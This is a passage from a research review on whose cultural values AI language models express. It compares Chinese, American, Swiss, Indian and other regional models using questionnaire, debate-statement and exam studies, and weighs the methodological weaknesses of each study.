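
The survey didn't test how Qwen applied the Charter. To test this, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer worse step by step, then checked whether the judge's scores fell accordingly. The judge was also Qwen3-32B, so the test shows that it could recognise flaws it had introduced itself, not that Swiss readers would have ranked two competent answers in the same order. An article that asks the AI to handle conflicts between values openly leaves much to the judge's discretion, so Qwen's own leanings could affect the scores. Those leanings could also have reached Apertus through the borrowed answers, since Liu and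 colleagues found that a teacher model's preferences can pass to its students. Apertus is still not a copy of Qwen, because the Charter constrained the judge, and Llama and Apertus itself wrote many of the answers.

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continues from the first version's weights, so it started with whatever that version had learned. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, call pluralism a founding goal and describe a separate final stage of training on the Charter. The 8-billion-parameter model went through this stage, but the released 70-billion-parameter model did not. The Charter, formerly called the Swiss AI Charter, is now the Apertus Charter, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

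In April, slides published by CSCS (2026) still described training without direct human feedback, with several open-weight models as judges. People may soon have more influence, because in September the Apertus team gained access to voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). But Proton has customers worldwide, so their feedback will not necessarily reflect Swiss opinion.

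## Questionnaire studies comparing Chinese and American models

The Apertus team trained its model from scratch but used Qwen to judge its answers, so training from scratch does not by itself determine whose values a model expresses. China offers the clearest test of whether a model's origin shapes its answers. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot all train strong models of their own, the Chinese public differs from Americans on many survey questions, and the government requires AI models to reflect "core socialist values". These models are made domestically but are not national models, and their makers did not necessarily set out to match the Chinese public's views.

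Two studies released within three months of each other reached opposite conclusions. They had one Chinese model in common, so differences between the models tested can't fully explain the disagreement.

### Twenty models and two surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. The American models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

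One survey was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 (MFQ-2), in which respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. One statement, for example, is that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The statements cover six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. For comparison, the researchers had answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American people.

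The other was the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. The researchers used 19 of the 290 questions in its latest wave. In each, respondents rate how justifiable an action is, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The human answers came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. The researchers could not use questions about political regimes because the Chinese data had gaps there, so the comparison is mostly about personal and family morality.

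Each model took each survey 20 times under each of six conditions. The survey was in English or Chinese, and the instructions told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality. The researchers then averaged the 20 answers to each question.

### How ratings become a similarity score

People use rating scales differently. A lenient person may give most actions a 6 and a strict one a 2, even if they agree on which actions are worse. The researchers removed this difference by z-scoring, which means subtracting a respondent's own average from each rating and dividing by the spread (the standard deviation) of that respondent's ratings:

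z = (rating − own average) ÷ own spread

Here are invented ratings for four of the actions, with the z-scores in brackets:

| Respondent | Divorce | Homosexuality | Corporal punishment | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 7 (1) | 7 (1) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| Stricter American | 5 (1) | 5 (1) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−1) |
| Chinese | 5 (1) | 1 (−1) | 5 (1) | 1 (−1) |
| Model | 9 (1.26) | 7 (0.63) | 3 (−0.63) | 1 (−1.26) |

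The two Americans now have identical scores, because they rank the actions in the same way.

Cosine similarity then compares two respondents. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows, giving 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With z-scores, the calculation is short:

similarity = sum of the products of matching z-scores ÷ number of questions

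For the model and either American, the products are 1.26, 0.63, 0.63 and 1.26, which gives a similarity of 0.95. For the model and the Chinese respondent, the two middle products are negative, and the similarity is 0.32. Without z-scoring, the model's similarity would have been 0.98 to the first American and 0.80 to the Chinese respondent, because lists of positive numbers always score as fairly similar.

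After z-scoring, cosine similarity equals an ordinary correlation. It captures which actions a respondent finds more acceptable than others, but not how permissive the respondent is overall. If the model had rated every action one point lower, on a scale with room for the lower ratings, its similarity to everyone would have stayed the same.

### Closer to Americans, wherever the model was made

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average .30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was about .285 for Chinese models and .315 for American ones (an interaction of .03 between respondent nationality and model origin). On the MFQ-2, the models were again more similar to Americans, by about .175, and Haslett and colleagues found no sign that this gap depended on a model's origin.

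To find out which questions were responsible, they removed each World Values Survey question, or each group of MFQ-2 statements, in turn and recalculated the similarities. On the MFQ-2, the statements about care were responsible. The models and the Americans rated these higher than any others, while the Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the questions about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and illicitly taking government benefits mattered most. The models and the Americans were more accepting of the first two than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of the other two. The Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

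The study included only two countries, so "more like Americans" means only that the models were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. They may resemble Swedes or Canadians more than either. Their answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment fit a liberal outlook that many Americans reject. The safer conclusion is that the Chinese and American models were about equally far from the Chinese respondents.

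### Chinese prompts, personas and refusals

Prompting in Chinese made the models' answers slightly more similar to those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, similarity was .042 higher when the prompt's language matched the respondent's nationality, .038 higher when the persona matched, and .008 higher when the model's origin matched. Switching from English to Chinese brings a model closer to Chinese respondents and moves it away from Americans, so it narrows the Americans' lead in similarity by twice the language figure, or about .08. The prompt's language therefore mattered about five times as much as the developer's nationality, though neither came close to closing the gap. On the MFQ-2, the corresponding effects were .017, .014 and .004.

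On the MFQ-2, telling a model that it was Chinese shifted the answers of Chinese models more than those of American models, but on the World Values Survey it shifted American models' answers slightly more.

Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5 each refused at least one World Values Survey question, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison on that survey. Giving the models a persona made more of them willing to answer, but the researchers still had to leave out DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B. Because DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 were never compared on the World Values Survey, the finding that all 20 models lean towards Americans rests on the MFQ-2.

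### An odd result for the human averages

As a check, Haslett and colleagues averaged the Chinese respondents' answers and compared the average with those of individual Chinese and American respondents. On the World Values Survey, the average was closer to the Chinese individuals, as one would expect. On the MFQ-2, it was slightly closer to the Americans.

A country's average can match foreigners better than its own people if its people disagree with each other more than the foreigners do. Suppose that nearly all Americans put care first and purity last, while Chinese respondents lean the same way on average but vary widely. Individual Americans would then match the Chinese average more closely than individual Chinese respondents would. Haslett and colleagues also take the result as a reminder of how much values vary within a society.

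This biases the MFQ-2 comparison towards Americans for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers tested whether the bias could explain the result and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. The MFQ-2 result therefore holds, but the World Values Survey result is better evidence because the human averages there did not show this bias and the samples were about five times as large.

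### The opposite conclusion from debate statements

In February 2026, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues concluded in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the values of the country that developed them. They thought survey questions were unlike anything a user would ask, so they collected statements such as "Unpaid internships should be banned" from Kialo, a website for structured debates. They kept 281 statements and asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B to list arguments for and against each one, then agree or disagree with it.

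Each statement counted towards one or more of the six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned counted as low power distance, meaning low acceptance of hierarchy. The American models generally agreed and the Chinese models tended to disagree, which fits the two countries' scores in Hofstede's data. The researchers found similar matches on all six dimensions.

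Three choices in the study's design may help explain why it disagrees with Haslett and colleagues.

The tested models, GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, helped to label the statements. Each was prompted in English and Chinese to vote on which dimensions a statement was relevant to and to score what agreeing with it meant, from −2 to +2. The same labels were used to score all four models' answers, so labelling alone could not have created a difference between the Chinese and American models. But the labels could make a difference of opinion look like a cultural one. For example, the American models agreed that Britain should stay in the European Union if the only alternative was a hard Brexit. This counted as a wish to avoid uncertainty, but it may just as well have been a view about Brexit.

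Four people checked a sample of the labels. They confirmed about 95% of the links between statements and dimensions, and their median scores were usually within about half a point of the models'. The four had American, EU and Eastern European backgrounds, so the check provides little evidence of how Chinese readers would have understood the statements.

The main comparison also covered only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed. Suppose there are 60 statements about individualism, and both groups answer 50 of them identically, taking the individualist side on 30 and the collectivist side on 20. They disagree on the other 10, and the American models take the individualist side on 6 of those. If each individualist answer counts as 1 and each collectivist answer as −1, the American models average 0.20 and the Chinese models 0.13, which is nearly the same. On the 10 disputed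 statements alone, the averages are 0.20 and −0.20, so the groups look like opposites. Almost any set of disputed statements would produce this result, because disagreeing with a statement is scored as the reverse of agreeing with it.

Finally, the researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 100, like Hofstede's national scores, and plotted models and countries side by side. But a 60 for a model does not measure the same thing as a 60 for China, because Hofstede's respondents answered questions about jobs and daily life, whereas the models answered questions about internships and Brexit.

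### What all the statements show

Negru and colleagues also published each model's average over all the statements relevant to a dimension, including those on which the groups agreed. The table gives these averages for American models in English and Chinese models in Chinese, with the average for each pair:

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | US pair | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 | Chinese pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
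| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Drive for achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.46 | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.11 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

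On every dimension, the gap between the two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, is larger than the average gap between the American and Chinese models. The researchers acknowledge that DeepSeek's scores for hierarchy, achievement and indulgence look more American than Chinese. They suggest that its developers may have had international users in mind, or that the two Chinese models capture different sides of Chinese culture. The second explanation is hard to test, because almost any score could reflect some side of the culture in a country of 1.4 billion people.

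The study still offers some evidence that a model's country of origin matters. The Chinese and American pairs differ in the direction Hofstede's data would predict on five of the six dimensions, and they are practically equal on uncertainty avoidance. But with two models per country, one unusual model can decide the result, and most of the Chinese pattern comes from Qwen.

Qwen2.5-72B is also the model that both studies tested. Negru and colleagues found it close to Chinese values on all six dimensions, while Haslett and colleagues found it closer to Americans on the MFQ-2. Both studies used the same weights, so much of the disagreement must come from their methods.

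### Other comparisons

Hofstede's framework alone does not explain the difference. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's own 24-question survey to eight models, 50 times each, and compared the results with six countries. DeepSeek V3.1 was closer to the United States than any other model, including GPT-5. On a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100, the two DeepSeek models differed from China's scores by an average of over 40 points per dimension, and each differed from the United States' scores by less than 20. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, which is a reason to be careful with all the rankings. These two American models may have absorbed Iranian values, or the survey, which was written to compare groups of employees, may measure something else when a chatbot fills it in.

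Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used the same survey in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, but told five American and five Chinese models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in 20 languages. Both groups imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people, and the Chinese models imitated Americans better than the American models did. This tests what a model knows about a country rather than which values it expresses when nobody assigns it a role, so a model that knows little about Chinese opinion could still share it.

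Some studies have found that Chinese models score higher on collectivism and American models on individualism. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) found this pattern when it compared four models from each country, including ERNIE 4.0 and GPT-4. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic et al., 2025) reported a much starker contrast from 200 questions about dilemmas and social situations. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and Baidu's ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. That paper deserves little weight because its methods section names ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples of the Chinese model it might have used, each question was put to the models once, and the text repeats part of its literature review and its main table.

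Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, used eight tasks from cross-cultural psychology instead of opinion surveys. In one, people decide which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because seagulls are found there, and Americans more often pair the two animals. The researchers ran each task 100 times for each combination of model origin and prompt language, using GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 for text and separate models for drawing pictures. A model's origin did not reliably predict its results, and the American models often showed the habits that psychologists associate with East Asians. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither a model's origin nor the language of the prompt makes it behave like a person from the corresponding culture.

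### Whether the scores survive a change of wording

A person who strongly agrees with "I follow the rules" will usually disagree with "I ignore the rules", but language models often agree with both. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. People's scores on statements for and against a trait correlated at about −.7 to −.8, while models' scores correlated positively, at .61 to .81. Meyer and colleagues estimate that habits of answering, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81–90% of the variation in models' answers and 9–16% in people's.

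Z-scoring corrects for the simplest of these habits in the Haslett comparison. If a model adds one point to every answer, subtracting its average removes that point. Z-scoring does not correct for a habit that depends on the question, such as agreeing more with statements that sound kind. That habit would raise a model's score for care, the concern on which models and Americans resembled each other most.

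GYROval tests how stable a model's answers are. It presents 224 short situations, each with two acceptable choices, one more traditional or obedient and the other more secular or independent-minded. Didenko and colleagues gave it to 20 models and varied the subject, the model's role, the language (English or Russian) and the amount of randomness in the answers. Changing the role had the largest effect. The models chose the secular or independent option 80% of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57% of the time when acting as a user's agent.

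The models' ranking changed less across the four roles than their scores did. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was .74 for questions about obedience and independence and .51 for those about religion and secularism, compared with .25 expected by chance. The top and bottom of the ranking were fairly stable, but some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places out of 20. A small difference between two models may therefore disappear when their role changes.

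The test used a single prompt template for all the situations, without rewording, and always presented the two choices in the same order. Where the researchers could automatically identify the more secular or independent choice, it came second 91.5% of the time, so a model that tends to pick the second answer would look more secular than it is.

GYROval also has no human comparison group, but it gives some indication of how much a model's national origin matters. DeepSeek v3.2 picked the second choice in about 66% of cases and Qwen3-Max in about 64%. The American models ranged from 55% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Chinese models fall well within the American range, which is consistent with a developer's training choices mattering more than its nationality.

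*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test of wording. The researchers put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models and compared the answers with those of people in 13 combinations of language and country. When they asked Qwen3-235B in the local language without naming a country, its answers were .034 further from the local population's, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they asked in English. When they asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, its answers were .034 closer. GPT-5.4 improved by .073 when asked for a prediction, but only by .031 when asked to play the person. How well a model appears to fit a country can therefore depend on how the question is asked.

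Even a stable questionnaire score may not predict what a model does elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite STONIC, a study that compared models' answers on a values questionnaire with how the same models completed everyday situations in their own words. The typical correlation was .04, or almost none. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a moral questionnaire gave the same models different profiles in different languages, and treats such results as a supplement to studies of models' actual decisions. These findings weaken both sides of the argument about Chinese models. For example, a Chinese model that rates divorce as an American would might still give a couple in Chengdu advice that their parents would approve of.

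### Newer models

All the models in the Haslett and Negru comparisons have successors. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, half of the Negru sample, date from 2024. *Beyond Alignment* (2026), a study of value diversity among AI agents, lists Qwen3.5-27B from February 2026, GPT-5.4 from March and Claude Opus 4.7 from April, and developers have since released successors to those too.

Research on newer models covers only parts of the original comparison. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three American models, including GPT-5.4, on ten personal dilemmas, posed as if by people from ten countries. It compared 840 pieces of advice with World Values Survey data. Overall, the advice was more individualistic than local opinion, most of all for Nigeria, but for Japan it was more traditional than people there are. The American half of the pattern therefore persists in newer models, and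 in advice as well as in ratings. The study included no Chinese models. Wedgwood and colleagues, who did not set out to compare models by origin, included one, Qwen3-235B, but Haslett and colleagues had already tested it.

### Why Chinese and American models might agree

One explanation is that developers everywhere train on much the same web text. About half of the text in the web archive Common Crawl is in English, and a developer who needs trillions of words can hardly avoid it. In an indirect test of this explanation, Sukiennik and colleagues found that models imitated a country better when its main language made up more of the web. But the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it may account for much of the correlation by itself, and the calculation counts English text written in Britain, India and elsewhere toward its share. China also has much less web content than the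 size of its economy would suggest, which may partly explain why Chinese developers rely on foreign text.

Chinese developers may also have trained their models on answers from American ones. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing so, and users have seen DeepSeek identify itself as GPT-4. Liu and colleagues showed in other models that a model's value preferences can pass to models trained on its answers. Whether this happened often enough to shape the models in these surveys is unknown, because the companies do not publish their training data. It would also explain only how American leanings spread, not how the American models acquired them.

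Post-training may also matter. Developers in both countries teach models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the MFQ-2 means by care. Haslett and colleagues consider this a straightforward explanation for the MFQ-2 results but a less convincing one for the World Values Survey, where someone first has to decide whether divorce or corporal punishment counts as a harm. Hu and colleagues also cite post-training as the reason both countries' models answered questions about their feelings like relentlessly cheerful assistants. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments support the general idea, because most of a model's expressed values came from the example answers used in post-training. However, Negru and colleagues think post-training is also the most likely source of the national differences they found. An explanation that fits both the similarities and the differences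 needs a direct test.

None of these studies retrained a Chinese model to test which cause was responsible. Researchers could start with the open base version of Qwen and train two copies, one on example answers written by people in China and the other on answers written by Americans. If both copies still answered the MFQ-2 like Americans, pretraining would probably be the cause. If their answers diverged, post-training would be the stage for a government to fund.

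## Tests of regional models against their own populations

Retraining one model on two countries' answers would help explain why Chinese and American models agree. Makers of regional models, which are built for one country or group of languages, do half of that experiment when they train a global model further on local text. Where both versions are public, researchers can check whether the adapted model answers more like the country's people than global models do, and whether the extra training is the reason. Some regional models are national models, and others are purely private.

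### Six Indian models and the average American

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models built for India, which it calls Indic models, with six global ones. The Indic models included Sarvam-M, Nanda and Airavata. The global models included Mistral 3.1 and Llama 3.1, which are of similar size, and GPT-4o as a stronger reference. Two of the tests covered values and two covered everyday practices.

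For the first test of values, each model answered ten World Values Survey questions 100 times each, including one on how important God is in the respondent's life. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. India lies in the traditional, survival-minded corner, and none of the twelve models landed there. When the prompts were in English and didn't mention India, every Indic model was farther from India on the map than the United States is.

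This result shows how far a model is from India but not in which direction. If India is at 0 on some scale and the United States is at 4, models at 5 and −5 are both farther from India than the United States is, but only the model at 5 is on the American side. The map also represents each country as a single point, so it can show whether a model matches the average Indian but not whether it reflects how much Indians disagree.

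Telling the global models to answer as an average person in India moved their answers about 20% closer to Indians' answers, while the same instruction moved the Indic models only 6% closer. Asking in Hindi moved the Indic models 18% closer, mostly as a side effect of moving them towards Americans' answers. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M's answers were closer to Indians' than Americans' are, but those of Mistral 3.1, the French model it is based on, were closer still.

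Instructing the model to predict local answers might have worked better. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, India was among the countries where this helped most. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and small on trust in institutions and democracy. But someone who asks a chatbot for advice doesn't get a prediction of local answers.

The second test of values used 94 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes Survey on which Indians and Americans answer differently. It compared how the model spread its answers over the options with how each public did, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. (GPT-4o dropped out, because the researchers could not get the probabilities they needed from it.) They then put the difference on a common scale:

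tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) ÷ (1 − similarity between India and the US)

A tilt of 1 means fully Indian and −1 means fully American. If the two publics have a similarity of 0.55 on a question, and the model's similarity is 0.40 to the Indian public and 0.49 to the American public, its tilt is (0.40 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or −0.2.

When the questions were in English, no model tilted towards India by more than chance could explain. Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, further towards the Americans than Mistral 3.1. Krutrim-2 and Nanda also leaned towards the Americans, while the three smallest Indic models were near zero. Agarwal and colleagues count neutrality as a failure in a model made for one community. But the small models may just have understood little, since a model that hardly understood the questions and spread its answers evenly would also tend to score near zero. When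 the questions were in Hindi, two of the small models tilted slightly towards India, by 0.07 and 0.04.

One question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of respondents called it somewhat or very good, 28% called it bad and the rest refused to answer. In the United States, 82% called it bad. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", so its answers were closer to the Americans' than to the Indians', but far less varied. To score well on this question, its developers would have to make it favour military rule about half the time, which many Indians would object to.

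### What the extra training did

The practice tests covered customs, such as which god Hindus worship as a monkey, and etiquette, such as whether a dinner guest may eat with the left hand. Agarwal and colleagues found no advantage for the Indic models on either. Every model did better on questions about American customs than on questions about Indian ones, by an average of 16 percentage points. The 46 Indian questions may have been harder than the 20 American ones, which could explain part of the gap.

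Comparing each Indic model with its own base avoids this problem, since both answered the same questions:

| Base model | Indic model | Correct on India | Correct on the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Three of the four models were less accurate about India after training for India. This is probably because further training overwrites some of what a model has learned, and Hindi text doesn't necessarily describe Indian customs. Translated instructions about spreadsheets, for instance, would improve a model's Hindi without adding to its knowledge of India.

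To see whether this affects users, the researchers had 115 Indians write short texts, including essays on a favourite festival and a favourite food. Some wrote alone, and others had suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Suggestions from both models shifted the writing towards Western habits or an outsider's exotic picture of India. The study found no sign that the Indian model preserved Indian ways of writing, though with only 24 to 36 people in each group, it could have missed a modest difference between the two models.

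### Exams and native speakers in six languages

India may be an unusually hard case because it has many languages and its models are small. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages, using questions from naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table compares each regional model's score on its home exam with the best foreign model's score in the same size group, excluding GPT-4o, which has its own column.

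| Exam | Home model | Score | Best foreign model of its size | Score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85% | Mistral-123B | 68% | 82% |
| Chinese | Qwen2-7B | 85% | Ministral-8B | 55% | 82% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95% | Qwen2-72B | 90% | 98% |
| French | Ministral-8B | 87% | Qwen2-7B | 90% | 98% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 72% | Mistral-123B | 57% | 88% |
| Korean | Exaone 3 | 45% | Qwen2-7B | 43% | 88% |
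| Thai | Typhoon | 46% | Qwen2-7B | 48% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3 | 61% | Llama 3 8B | 62% | 95% |

Models that companies in China, France and South Korea trained from scratch mostly scored higher than foreign models of the same size on tests of their own populations. The two models adapted from Llama 3 did not, and both scored about a point below Llama 3 itself. A point is only one or two questions, so adaptation appears to have made no difference. One of the two, Nordic-Llama3, is also Swedish but was tested on Norway. GPT-4o scored higher than every regional model except Qwen, but it is probably many times the size of the 8-billion-parameter models, so its result shows little about the value of local training.

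Qwen's lead also calls for caution, because its training may have covered similar questions. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test on which Alibaba reports Qwen's results, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored exactly as well as one ten times larger.

Exams like these test knowledge rather than values. Chae and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to rate the models' answers to questions about social life, from 1 to 5, for fluency and for fit with local norms. In Thai, Llama 3 got 1.0 for fluency and 3.5 for fit. Typhoon, its Thai adaptation, got 3.0 for both. The extra training had made unreadable Thai passable, but the content fit Thai norms no better. With 15 raters across six languages, each score comes from only two or three people, so the half-point drop in fit may be noise, but the two-point gain in fluency is probably real.

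The best result for a home model came from a task in which the models continued a passage from a well-known novel. HyperClovaX scored 4.7 for fit in Korean, and GPT-4o scored 4.3. On the questions about social life, HyperClovaX scored 4.3 and GPT-4o scored 4.8.

### How much culture the training data contains

The Thai ratings agree with a broader finding that a model's skill in a language does not correlate with its cultural alignment (Rystrøm and colleagues, 2025, summarised in *The Culture Funnel* by Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026). If so, a government that pays for more text in its language will get a more fluent model, but the model will reflect local values only as far as the text conveys them.

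Sahu and colleagues measured how often training data touches on culture. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from public datasets, counting anything from a festival or a dish to a political preference as cultural. Cultural content appeared in about 65% of the web pages in a pretraining collection, 12% of the prompts in a set of example answers, 18% of a set of preference comparisons, and under 1% of a set of reasoning problems. The share drops largely because developers now fill the later stages of training with mathematics, code and science.

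These shares are rough. Three people who labelled some of the same English items agreed only weakly. The researchers also labelled whole web pages but only the prompts in later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention a wedding than a one-line question is. Neither problem could plausibly explain a fall from 65% to 1%.

India came up more often than any other place in the cultural items, in both the pretraining collection and the example answers. This is partly because the pretraining sample took an equal number of pages from most languages, which favours India because it has so many. Still, if models don't answer like Indians even when India appears this often in the data, the problem is not a lack of mentions. Text can mention a country often and contain few of its people's opinions, as a travel guide to Jaipur does.

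Sahu and colleagues then tried two remedies on Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model. First, they trained the finished model further on only the cultural examples, about 475,000 in all. This raised its accuracy on etiquette questions by 0.2 points but lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Second, they trained on all 3.1 million examples with the labels attached, so that a question about greetings in Thailand carried markers for culture and for the country. They removed the markers from half the prompts so that the model had to learn to supply them itself. Compared with training on the same examples without markers, accuracy on etiquette rose by 8 points, while knowledge of everyday customs fell by 1 point. This suggests that, at least for etiquette, how a developer presents the data can matter more than the amount of data.

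### Training on what people say they value

None of the models described so far had training data that stated what a population values. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) made such data for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. They surveyed 205 volunteers online and kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half endorsed. They then used a language model to turn local news reports into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the 40 values, and had these translated into Sinhala.

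The researchers trained three open models on this material, mixed with general Sinhala examples, and tested them on 1,000 new items. Each item gives two statements, and the model has to say whether the first, the second, both or neither is justifiable. Some answers named none of these options. The last column of the table excludes those answers, on the assumption that the researchers had marked them wrong.

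| Model and training method | Correct, all answers | Correct, usable answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights | 61% → 86% | 75% → 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, small set of added weights | 61% → 79% | 75% → 80% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small set of added weights | 65% → 74% | 75% → 74% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small set of added weights | 73% → 57% | 73% → 57% |

More than half of the smallest model's 25-point gain came from learning to give an answer in the required form, as did the 9-billion-parameter model's entire gain. Aya-Expanse got much worse, although after the same training it wrote the best English explanations of any model on held-out items in the training format. Its skill in explaining Sri Lankan values did not carry over to judging by them. Muthugala and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between explaining and choosing, and think that longer or different training might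 fix it.

Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters and no Sri Lankan training, scored 95%. The simplest explanation is that little in the test is specific to Sri Lanka. The values it covers include health, generosity and determination, and telling the models to judge by Sri Lankan rather than universal standards changed their scores only slightly. A value could count as national even if 49% of the volunteers didn't endorse it. Every training example supported its value, so a model couldn't learn when Sri Lankans would set a value aside.

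The strongest evidence that such training can work comes from the group behind the Indian study. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a survey that had nationally representative samples in 92. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday questions with a preferred and a rejected reply. For example, the answers of a woman who had put family far above leisure might become a question about cancelling a holiday to look after a parent, with the preferred reply favouring cancelling. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. The researchers then used preference training to make separate versions of Llama 3.1 for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

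They tested these versions on a different instrument, the 900 dilemmas of LLM-GLOBE, and compared the results with scores from a study of about 17,300 middle managers. The average error fell by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the model only the user's country reduced the error by at most 6.3%. With an equal number of training examples for India, conversations with model-invented personas reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey-based data reduced it by 18.1%, so part of the improvement came from using real people's answers.

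GPT-5 Mini was one of three models that wrote the training data, and it also graded the dilemmas, so its scores may reflect how closely the replies matched its own idea of Japan. Human judges in India, Brazil and Japan provide a check. They saw pairs of replies without knowing which model had written them and picked the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained version with a probability of 0.66 overall, where 0.50 is chance, with 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and a statistically uncertain 0.58 in Brazil. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the difference in an ordinary conversation would be smaller.

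The gains therefore hold outside the training format, but they add less diversity than they seem to. The five trained versions kept only about 18% of the variation between the five countries. Training on the preferred replies alone, as example answers, kept 30%. For example, suppose three countries score 4, 5 and 6 on some scale, and the original model scores 3. Training that moves its three versions to 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 cuts the average error from 2 to 0.6, but leaves the versions nearly identical.

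Attitudes to equality between men and women barely changed on average across the five versions. *PLURAL* suggests that this is because of the model's existing safety training, since matching some countries more closely would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. A government that wants a model to reflect its citizens' values would have to decide whether to include support for unequal rights to work if its citizens hold that view.

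### Disagreement within a country

These tests all compare a model with a country's average or its overall spread of answers. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset that shows what such a target leaves out. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in standard values questionnaires, then chose realistic situations that they thought revealed their culture, ranked the values at stake in each and wrote what they considered a good answer.

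On a questionnaire covering ten basic values, including security, conformity and self-direction, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and whole cultures differed by 0.354. If a developer replaced a model's Japanese target with the Korean average, this would remove a difference of roughly 0.35, but the model would still differ by roughly 0.31 from many of its Korean users, depending on their age, sex or region.

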